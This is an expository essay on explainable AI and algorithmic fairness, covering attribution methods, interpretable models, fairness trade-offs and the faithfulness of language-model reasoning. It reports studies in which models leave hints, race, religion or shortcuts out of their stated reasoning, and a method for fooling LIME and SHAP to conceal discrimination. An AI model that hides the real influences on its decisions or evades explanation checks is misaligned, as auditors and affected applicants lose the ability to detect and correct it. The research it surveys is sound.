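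In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise randomly shuffled labels for the training images. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant to the prediction.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) complicates these results, once considered settled, by pointing out that the outcome depends on the task. If a picture contains a single object, almost any map will outline it. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed the randomisation test when the pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label. A method can therefore fail the test because of the pictures the tester chose. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is faithful, since a map may depend on the model and still misdescribe it.

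### When methods disagree

Another check is to run several explanation methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several methods, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One recalled a loan refusal for which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in the other.

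Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on tables, text and images. One of the models was a neural network that predicted defendants' COMPAS risk group from seven facts about each. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, there were several defendants for whom the two methods ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On images, agreement varied with whether the methods scored patches or pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored whole patches of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and another gradient method, compared pixel by pixel, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

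The paper's best-known figure is that 86 per cent of practitioners resolve conflicts between explanations by rules of thumb or do not know how to resolve them. It comes from only 14 people, so it is weak evidence about the profession. The 14 were part of a second group of 25, whom Krishna and colleagues also asked to choose between conflicting explanations. The reasons this group gave for its choices are more informative. Its members often preferred a method for its theory or recent publication, or because its answer matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is worrying in an audit, which is meant to find out whether the model does something nobody expected.

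Explanations can disagree without any of them being false. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in income, whereas a SHAP value compares the applicant with other people. The disagreement becomes a problem when someone reads each of them as "the reason". *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree more often. This would help practitioners, but the agreement would no longer be independent confirmation, because training would have produced it.

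### What an attribution cannot tell the applicant

Suppose the woman asks whether her score would rise if she earned slightly more. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for flexible models, we cannot reliably answer such questions from SHAP values alone.

Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the comparison group's average. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the contribution it would have got from its function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

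The theorem also requires that the input can take a range of values around the applicant's own, and that some of the comparison group fall outside the range she is asking about. The family of possible models must be flexible enough to behave in any given way for inputs near hers and still vary freely elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

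For example, two networks might use only income, and both give the woman a score of 0.10 and applicants an average score of 0.50. Completeness requires income's contribution to be -0.40 in both. But if she earned 1,000 euros more, the first network would give her 0.15 and the second 0.05. The second can keep its average at 0.50 by scoring other applicants slightly differently. Because the attribution is identical for both networks, she cannot use it to determine which one scored her.

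In the general version, a user has two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the applicant, for instance that the score rises with income or that it falls, and chooses between them using only the attribution. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of switching to the second when that one is true. Each is measured on the least favourable model. Then

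$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on both, so no reading of the attribution can guarantee better than guessing.

This is a worst-case result, and real networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approvals, and varied one input at a time to see how the networks responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, where the networks were probably simpler, but no method did well on images.

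Later work reaches similar conclusions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and shows that giving credit to groups of inputs avoids the problem. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested 116 features inside a language model. In one of its two set-ups, SHAP values had a correlation of 0.26 with how much the output changed when the researchers altered a feature. Their correlation with the direction of the change was about -0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

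Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. To answer the woman's question, the bank only has to enter her application again with a slightly higher income. Broader questions take more queries. Finding out whether a model is sensitive to any of ten inputs, with a detection rate above 90 per cent and no false alarms, could take about 20,000 queries, and only if the model's output cannot change too abruptly. Counterfactual explanations are easy to check this way, because a single query can show whether a statement such as "You would have passed with 9,000 euros more" is true of the model.

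### No agreed standard of correctness

No one has the true explanation to compare with, so researchers usually measure faithfulness by removing the inputs that an attribution ranks highest and seeing how much the model's output changes. Sarpong and Commey describe several faithfulness measures that are not equivalent. One checks whether the contributions add up to the change in the output, a test that complete methods like SHAP pass automatically. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods depends heavily on what the tester puts in place of the removed pixels. The measures also conflict with one another, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), so an analyst who hopes to use a faithfulness score to choose between LIME and SHAP must first decide which score to use.

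Several groups have responded by calling for formal definitions. *Position* (2026) reports that the field has no consensus on what an explanation is and no gold-standard definition of feature-based explanations. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) criticizes popular methods for assigning importance to inputs that are statistically independent of the outcome.

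Their complaint shows why one definition may not be enough. Suppose the bank's records add one-off bonuses to salaries, and only salary predicts repayment. A good model would subtract the bonus. SHAP would then give the bonus a negative contribution, which is faithful to the model, although bonuses have nothing to do with repayment. An engineer checking the model needs to know that it subtracts bonuses, but a customer might conclude that bonuses make people default.

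Proposed definitions of explanation differ in strictness. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) would count only "provably correct" information as an explanation, which would exclude most of what companies now offer as explanations. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation in relation to an audience, a language and a purpose, and calls a model explainable only if an accurate representation of it can suit all three.

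*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives the most testable definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful for a stated set of changes to the input if it predicts their effects to within a stated tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for inputs changed in that way. The second requirement addresses the problem that SHAP feeds a model imaginary people, such as low earners in a district where none live. It also means that developers can't simply apply the definition to a finished network, because they have to train the network with the explanation in mind.

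### When the explainer has a stake

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that a bank explaining why it refused a loan, unlike the people discussed so far, does not want the right answer. Engineers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation they can get. The bank knows that the customer may use the explanation against it, so it would prefer one that she cannot challenge.

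Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, and that a bank can influence the explanation by choosing the method, its settings, the comparison data and even the model. Their tests on small public datasets show how much freedom this gives. In a German credit dataset, a common type of black-box model allowed more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. On diabetes data, two models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model. On breast-cancer data, SHAP's explanations of a model with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to tell from its explanations of a model trained on random labels.

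Each of these choices is defensible, so the bank can generate several explanations and send the one least likely to cause trouble without lying. The customer would receive a harmless-looking explanation whether or not the bank had something to hide, so the explanation is weak evidence for her. Researchers have also shown that a company can design explanations to hide a model's discrimination.

A regulator could prescribe the method, settings and comparison group in advance. This seems a better answer than Bordt and colleagues acknowledge. The choice would be somewhat arbitrary, but so are many accounting rules, and they still stop companies from picking whichever figure suits them. But the bank could still choose among equally accurate models. Bordt and colleagues also point out that an examiner would need to query the model just to check that the explanations relate to it, and anyone who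 can do that may as well test the model directly and ignore the explanations.

They limit their criticism to conflicts of interest, and accept that post-hoc explanations help with debugging and scientific discovery.

### Useful approximations

Rudin argues that any explanation simpler than a black-box model must be wrong for some inputs, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If one in ten explanations is wrong and users cannot tell which, she argues, they cannot trust any of them.

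Taken literally, this would rule out much of science. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, yet it explains why a sealed can bursts in a fire. Idealisations deliberately leave out detail, and they work when that detail makes little difference to the answer. LIME's weighted sum, which is meant to hold only for applications like the woman's, can be useful in the same way.

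This is a good defence when users can find out where the approximation fails. Engineers can measure gases, so they know that the gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressure. A refused applicant cannot test the bank's network in that way. The defence also does not cover Rudin's example of the rule about race, which cites a factor that did not produce the prediction in place of the factors that did.

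### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin's remedy is to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, since their explanation is the calculation itself. Her main example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
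3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this list is about as accurate as COMPAS. It looks like something a person might have jotted down, but a program called CORELS found it by minimising

$$\frac{\text{number of people misclassified}}{\text{number of people}}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

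Here $\lambda$ is the penalty for each extra rule. At 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to discard most of them without checking them, and it solved this problem in under a minute.

A model with few inputs also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff get 1 per cent of entries wrong, about three-quarters of COMPAS's long questionnaires will contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries.

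Rudin's reason for expecting such models in many fields rests on the variety of models that fit the same data about equally well. This variety is also the source of predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models disagree about particular people. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) gives a formal definition. If $R$ is a model's error rate and $\varepsilon$ a small allowance, a problem has predictive multiplicity when some model $h$ satisfies

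$$R(h)-R(h_{\text{best}})\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad h(x_i)\neq h_{\text{best}}(x_i)\ \text{for at least one person } i$$

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) distinguishes this from cases where two models make the same predictions but rely on different inputs. Rudin argues that when the data permit a large and varied set of accurate models, the set probably includes a simple one. She presents this as a conjecture, and it is plausible for tables of meaningful facts.

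But multiplicity also makes a clear model less useful to the applicant. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two competing models that make the same yes-or-no predictions but put one person's risk at 9.3 and 40.0 per cent. The invented bank, with its limit of 20 per cent, would lend to that person if it used the first model but not if it used the second. Even if the second were a simple points system and the bank showed every step, the refusal would depend on which model the bank had picked.

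### What simplicity costs

On tabular data, simple models are often as accurate as complex ones, or nearly so. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models predicted default just as well, and her team's interpretable model won a prize. Krishna and colleagues, who had no stake in this argument, provide some incidental support. On the defendants' data, their logistic regression, a weighted sum turned into a probability, was right 84 per cent of the time, the same as their neural network. On German credit data, the logistic regression was right 74 per cent of the time and the network 70. These are modest tests, because the models in the first were predicting COMPAS's own risk groups and the second had only 200 test applicants.

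Interpretable models are harder to build for images, and Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains there. Her alternative is a network that compares parts of a picture with examples from training, such as the head of a typical sparrow, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the networks it was built from. But a deep network still computes the similarities, so a person can follow only the last step.

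Rudin proposed banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well, or at least making companies report how well interpretable models perform. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which the company must prove that no interpretable model comes close to the black box's performance. Proving that no such model exists is very difficult, so this rule would nearly ban black boxes from those decisions. The more modest reporting requirement would still expose companies that never tried a simple model.

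### Clear models and their readers

A clear model is faithful by construction, but people may still misuse it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, and the model used either two or eight facts about each flat. For the flats used for comparison, the predictions were the same across conditions.

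People who saw the formula, which used two facts about each flat, were best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary flats, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. The formula added 350,000 dollars per bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

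The likely cause is too much information. When people made their own estimates before seeing the model, those shown the formula corrected the mistake better than in the earlier experiments. In the last experiment, a note pointing out the unusual flats nearly removed the difference. The participants were laypeople working online, and a judge who used the same three rules every day might do better. Still, the results suggest that people who can see how a model works won't always notice when it fails.

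A simple model is not necessarily public or fair. The formula behind COMPAS is simple, but its owner profits from keeping it secret, and Rudin sees no way around that without a change in policy. Her own rule list is public, and it predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no criminal record. If a court adopted it, a man of that age with no record could see why he was classed as a risk, but the classification would not change until he turned 21.

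## The reasons that language models give for their answers

Suppose the bank replaces its network with a large language model, a program that can answer questions in ordinary prose. An employee pastes in the woman's application and asks for a decision with reasons. The reply is a refusal, followed by a fluent paragraph about her debts.

The numbers from LIME and SHAP at least come from measurements of the model, while the paragraph of reasons is more text from the model that refused her. Developers train these models to write coherent and helpful replies, and this training does not guarantee that the stated reasons match the computation behind the refusal.

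Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call the reasons a language model gives for its answers self-explanations, and doubt that they are faithful to how the model reached those answers. They argue that a language model has no access to the process that generates its output. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision, and models tend to flatter their users and make things up. Self-explanations often persuade readers, even when the answer is wrong.

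### Reasoning before the answer and justification after it

If a model gives its decision before its reasons, the reasons cannot have caused the decision. If it writes its reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought, it computes the answer partly from that text, so the reasoning can affect the answer, much as notes on paper affect a person's long division. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before they reply, often in a separate channel from the answer.

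Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can still be a justification for an answer that was already determined. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) creates examples of both reasoning and justification by asking a model either to solve a problem step by step or to write convincing steps towards an answer given in the prompt. The bank's model might do the second without being asked if something in the application had already determined its answer.

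A model's written reasoning may justify an answer the model has already reached. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe two other possibilities. Writing the text may help the model compute its answer even though the text describes a different argument, or the model may hide information in its choice of words. Researchers test for the first of these by damaging the reasoning and for the second by paraphrasing it, then check whether the answer changes. To test whether the reasoning only justifies an earlier answer, they introduce something that influences the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

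### Planting a cause

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

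The score is then

$$\text{acknowledgement rate}=\frac{\text{switches where the reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

*CRoS* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which the hints point to wrong answers on questions the model had answered correctly. It also requires a statement in the reasoning that the hint influenced the answer, because a passing mention of the hint might be unrelated to the answer.

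Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that an answer suggested by a supposed expert could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits them with this kind of test. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied it to reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left the hint out was longer on average, so length does not show that the reasoning includes what influenced the answer.

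Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. These figures are rough because three ways of judging the same replies gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

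A hint may appear in a model's reasoning but not in its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which these models had followed a misleading hint. The hint was missing from the final answer in more than half of the cases, but it was missing from both the reasoning and the final answer in only 11.8 per cent. A bank's customer would normally receive only the final answer, so the bank's logs might contain a reason that its letter to her leaves out.

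### What an omission proves

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test treats an incomplete explanation as a false one. When they ran it on three small models, at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought failed. Yet in many of the failed cases, replacing the whole chain with three dots changed the model's answer, so the reasoning had affected the answer.

They also sampled many replies to each question. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50 per cent. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or consisted of black squares beside the answer.

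Their most useful finding is that part of a hint's effect can pass through reasoning that never mentions it. The hint leads the model to write a slanted argument, which then leads it to the answer. In such cases, the reasoning helps determine the answer even though it omits the hint.

The refused applicant, who gets one letter rather than 16, gains little from this distinction. If her religion led the model to judge her debts more harshly, a letter about her debts describes a real step in the process but omits the influence of her religion, which she could complain about.

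### Screening job applicants

Hiring is the best-documented case. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide which candidates to interview. They used real CVs from information technology and changed only the names and pronouns, so that the same CV seemed to come from a black or white candidate, or a man or a woman.

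Earlier studies had found that telling the model not to discriminate was enough to remove racial and sex differences. Karvonen and Marks kept such instructions in every prompt but added details that a real employer might include: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, and in some runs an order to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

The differences returned, reaching 12 percentage points in interview rates. With the description of Meta, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from about 2 points to 11. Every gap favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gaps, but deleting it left them about the same size.

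GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the gaps, so written reasoning can make a decision fairer. But under the top-10-per-cent rule, the gaps returned even with reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks then searched the models' stated reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. Neither check found any mention of race or sex. They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason, in a setting where it favoured black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 CVs, changing the demographic signal reversed the decision, and again the reasoning contained no acknowledgement of this.

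The models may have left race and sex out of their reasons partly because they were instructed not to consider them. The set-up also lacked detailed job descriptions, and developers have since replaced all these models. Still, a candidate who read only the stated reasons could not have discovered the difference, which Karvonen and Marks could see because they had both versions of each CV.

### Influences that nobody listed in advance

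Karvonen and Marks knew in advance which attributes to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for such attributes. One language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes attributes that might affect the decisions. For each attribute, a language model then writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes or reverses it, and the model under test makes a decision on each version. The program reports an unmentioned bias if the decisions flip significantly more often in one direction than in the other and the model's reasoning cites the attribute in no more than 30 per cent of the flips.

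They tried this on seven models in hiring, university admissions and lending. On 2,500 synthetic loan applications, five models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 favoured applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. A prepared list of protected attributes would not have included tone.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about religion. The model refused one, describing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and approved the other with the explanation that his creditworthiness outweighed the ratio. Religion came up as a reason in only 12.4 per cent of the flipped decisions.

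The model Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic facts far more often, sometimes adding that they were irrelevant to the loan. The program counts even a dismissal as a mention, so if a model called an attribute irrelevant but used it anyway, the program would not detect the bias. Grok's low count of unmentioned biases is therefore weak evidence that its reasoning is faithful.

The program has other limits. When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to be biased, the program caught 85 per cent of the cases. Rewriting an application to change one attribute can accidentally change others, and a quality check discarded 42 per cent of the proposed attributes. Some of the influences the program finds may be legitimate, and users must judge which ones are.

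### When stated reasons are informative

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the best case for self-explanations. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Their observers were other language models, which saw a decision about one person and predicted the decision about someone who differed in one or two facts. They made each prediction with and without the explanation. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without it and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the score is

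$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation produces. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, and the score is 0.30.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones, that had reached the same decision. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack, which counts against Herrewijnen and colleagues' claim that a model has no access to its own workings.

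Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations misled every observer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men.

These results are compatible with the hiring studies. An explanation that debts count heavily will help predict most loan decisions, even if it omits an attribute that changes one decision in 30. That explanation is useful to a developer who wants a general picture of the model, but someone checking for discrimination needs to know about the omitted attribute.

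Whether a model's reasoning is faithful also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. A model may be unable to do a long calculation without writing out the steps, and an error in those steps may then carry through to the result. Karvonen and Marks point out that screening a CV is different, because a model can easily write a plausible justification for either decision.

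As models improve, they may need written reasoning for fewer tasks. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can do far more without it than earlier models could, and that OpenAI acknowledged "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes a passage from Google's October 2026 safety report about a small training run that penalised what a model wrote in its reasoning. In that run, the share of improper shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

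### Intervening inside the model

Researchers who can open the model need not rely on what it writes. As a language model processes a CV, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists over texts about black people and over texts about white people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gave them a direction that tracks race, and they found one for sex in the same way. While the model screened CVs, they moved every list to the neutral midpoint along each direction:

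$$v'=v-\bigl(\langle v,u\rangle-b\bigr)\,u$$

Here $v$ is the original list, $u$ is the direction, $\langle v,u\rangle$ is how far $v$ lies along $u$, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. Everything else in the list stays the same.

In the four open models that Karvonen and Marks tested, this usually reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point, and always to under 2.5. It also worked on CVs without names, where the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group from a historically black or a mainly white university. They had found the direction using unrelated texts that signalled race openly, so its effect on these CVs is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the university. The side effects were modest, with scores on a general knowledge test falling by 0.1 to 3.7 points and the overall acceptance rate changing by at most 1.8 points.

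This is stronger evidence than a written reason, because changing the model's representation of race changed its decisions. But it requires access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents a model over the internet usually lacks. Someone also has to decide which attributes to look for. Karvonen and Marks looked for race, which they treated as black or white, and sex, which they treated as male or female. The method corrects a pattern across many decisions but doesn't give reasons for any one of them.

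Another approach, the natural language autoencoder, turns a model's internal state into a verbal description. Researchers evaluate the description by how well they can reconstruct the state from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares relying on this test to the early trust in chains of thought, which seemed valid because models that wrote them got more answers right. A description may be good enough to reconstruct the state and still not explain why the model refused a loan.

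## What explanations show about discrimination

Suppose a lender's model has a single input, the applicant's postcode. It approves everyone who lives north of the river and refuses everyone south of it. The town has two ethnic groups of equal size, A and B, and everyone applies for a loan. Eighty per cent of group A live in the north, but only 20 per cent of group B do, so the lender approves 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B.

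A refused applicant from group B asks for an explanation. The lender approves half of all applicants, so her score of 0 is 0.5 below the average. SHAP assigns the whole shortfall to her postcode and 0 to her group, which the model never uses. According to a counterfactual explanation, she would have got the loan if she had lived north of the river. Both explanations are faithful, but neither reveals the difference in approval rates between groups.

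If the same lender opened a branch in a town where half of each group lived on each side of the river, it would approve 50 per cent of both groups. A refused applicant there would get the same explanation, with -0.5 for her postcode and 0 for her group. The disparity in the first town depends on where other people live, and the only way to find it is to count the decisions for each group.

Conditional Shapley values, which fill in missing facts from similar applicants, would give a hint. In the first town they assign -0.15 to the woman's group and -0.35 to her postcode, because belonging to group B lowers the expected score from 0.5 to 0.2. But her neighbour from group A, refused under the same rule, would get +0.15 for his group and -0.65 for his postcode, as if the lender had given him a bonus for his group. The lender would also need to know each applicant's group to calculate these values.

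### Why leaving out race is not enough

The postcode in this example is a proxy, an input or target that stands in for something else. The lender may have left ethnicity out of the model in good faith, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) calls this approach naive because other inputs still encode the missing attribute. Deleting the postcode may not help much either, because a model with 30 inputs can recover similar information from an applicant's employer, school and shopping habits, even if each is only weakly related to ethnicity.

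Lawyers distinguish between treating people differently because of a protected attribute (disparate treatment) and applying a rule that disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the intent (disparate impact). Explanations are better suited to finding disparate treatment. If a model uses race directly, a faithful attribution should usually give race a nonzero score.

A dishonest lender can hide discrimination from explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that decided real cases by race but detected the artificial applicants these methods create and applied a harmless rule to them. The harmless input then often appeared in the explanations as the main reason. The trick worked more reliably on LIME than on SHAP.

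### Choosing a standard of fairness

Whether the 80 and 20 per cent approval rates are unfair depends on the standard. Statistical parity requires the same share of favourable decisions in each group, so the lender fails it. The lender also fails the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment law, because its lower approval rate is 25 per cent of the higher one and should be at least 80 per cent.

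The lender might reply that people in the north repay more often. Other standards therefore take account of whether people repay. A model's precision is the share of the people it labels high-risk who go on to default. Its true-positive rate is the share of defaulters it labels high-risk, and its false-positive rate is the share of reliable borrowers it labels high-risk. Predictive parity requires equal precision for both groups, and equalised odds requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates.

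All these standards describe groups. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar results. Checking it in a single case seems easier, but still requires someone to decide which differences matter. A lender that gives otherwise similar applicants different results because of their addresses meets this standard only if address is a legitimate difference.

One might hope to satisfy all the standards at once. Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) shows why this is usually impossible. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members who default. Out of $N$ people, $pN$ default, and the model correctly labels $\text{TPR}\cdot pN$ of them, where TPR is the true-positive rate. At a given precision, every correct label comes with $(1-\text{precision})/\text{precision}$ wrong ones. Dividing the wrong labels by the $(1-p)N$ people who repay gives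 the false-positive rate:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot\text{TPR}$$

A hypothetical model has a precision and a true-positive rate of 80 per cent in each of two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 50 and 20 per cent.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters labelled high-risk | 400 | 160 |
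| Reliable borrowers labelled high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| All reliable borrowers | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A reliable borrower in the first group is four times as likely to be wrongly labelled a defaulter as one in the second. The bank could lower the first group's false-positive rate to 5 per cent, but then the two groups would no longer have both the same true-positive rate and the same precision. Keeping the true-positive rate at 80 per cent would raise the first group's precision to 94 per cent, while keeping precision at 80 per cent would mean identifying only 100 of the group's 500 defaulters.

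Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A score is calibrated if people with the same score default equally often, whichever group they belong to. A calibrated score cannot have the same average for defaulters in both groups and also the same average for reliable borrowers in both groups, unless it predicts perfectly or the groups default at the same rate, and neither is common.

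### What the COMPAS dispute was about

Because of this arithmetic, ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about COMPAS. In ProPublica's data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. Among those labelled medium- or high-risk, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended, which supports Northpointe's claim of equal accuracy. ProPublica's complaint was that, among those who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had received such a label.

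The difference in base rates accounts for much of the gap in false positives. If precision had been 61 per cent and the true-positive rate 62 per cent for both groups, the false-positive rate would still have been 41 per cent for black defendants and 25 per cent for white defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than white ones, which widened the gap.

If Northpointe had published its formula and given each defendant an exact breakdown of their score, the breakdown would have been the same under either standard of fairness. A defendant who is not going to reoffend has reason to care about the false-positive rate, while a judge wants a given score to mean the same thing for everyone. Choosing between these standards requires judging which mistakes are worse, and the calculation of one person's score cannot settle that.

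The base rates may also be inaccurate, because ProPublica counted new arrests and police do not arrest everyone who commits a crime. If police watch one group more closely, its measured reoffending rises even if its behaviour is the same. A score can therefore satisfy every standard for predicting arrests and still be unfair as a prediction of crime.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

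The best-documented case of a misleading target comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines commercial software that picks patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

The records covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered whether to enrol those above the 55th. The algorithm used age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs, but not race.

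Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the patients' actual health. At the 97th percentile, black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The developers had trained the algorithm to predict medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. It predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, black patients later cost 5,147 dollars a year and white patients 4,995. But black patients cost 1,801 dollars less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made care harder to reach even for insured patients, and that distrust and doctors' attitudes may also have reduced its use. The algorithm therefore underestimated how ill black patients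 were, even though it predicted their costs accurately.

To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker black patients just below it, until patients on either side were equally ill. The black share of patients who automatically qualified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

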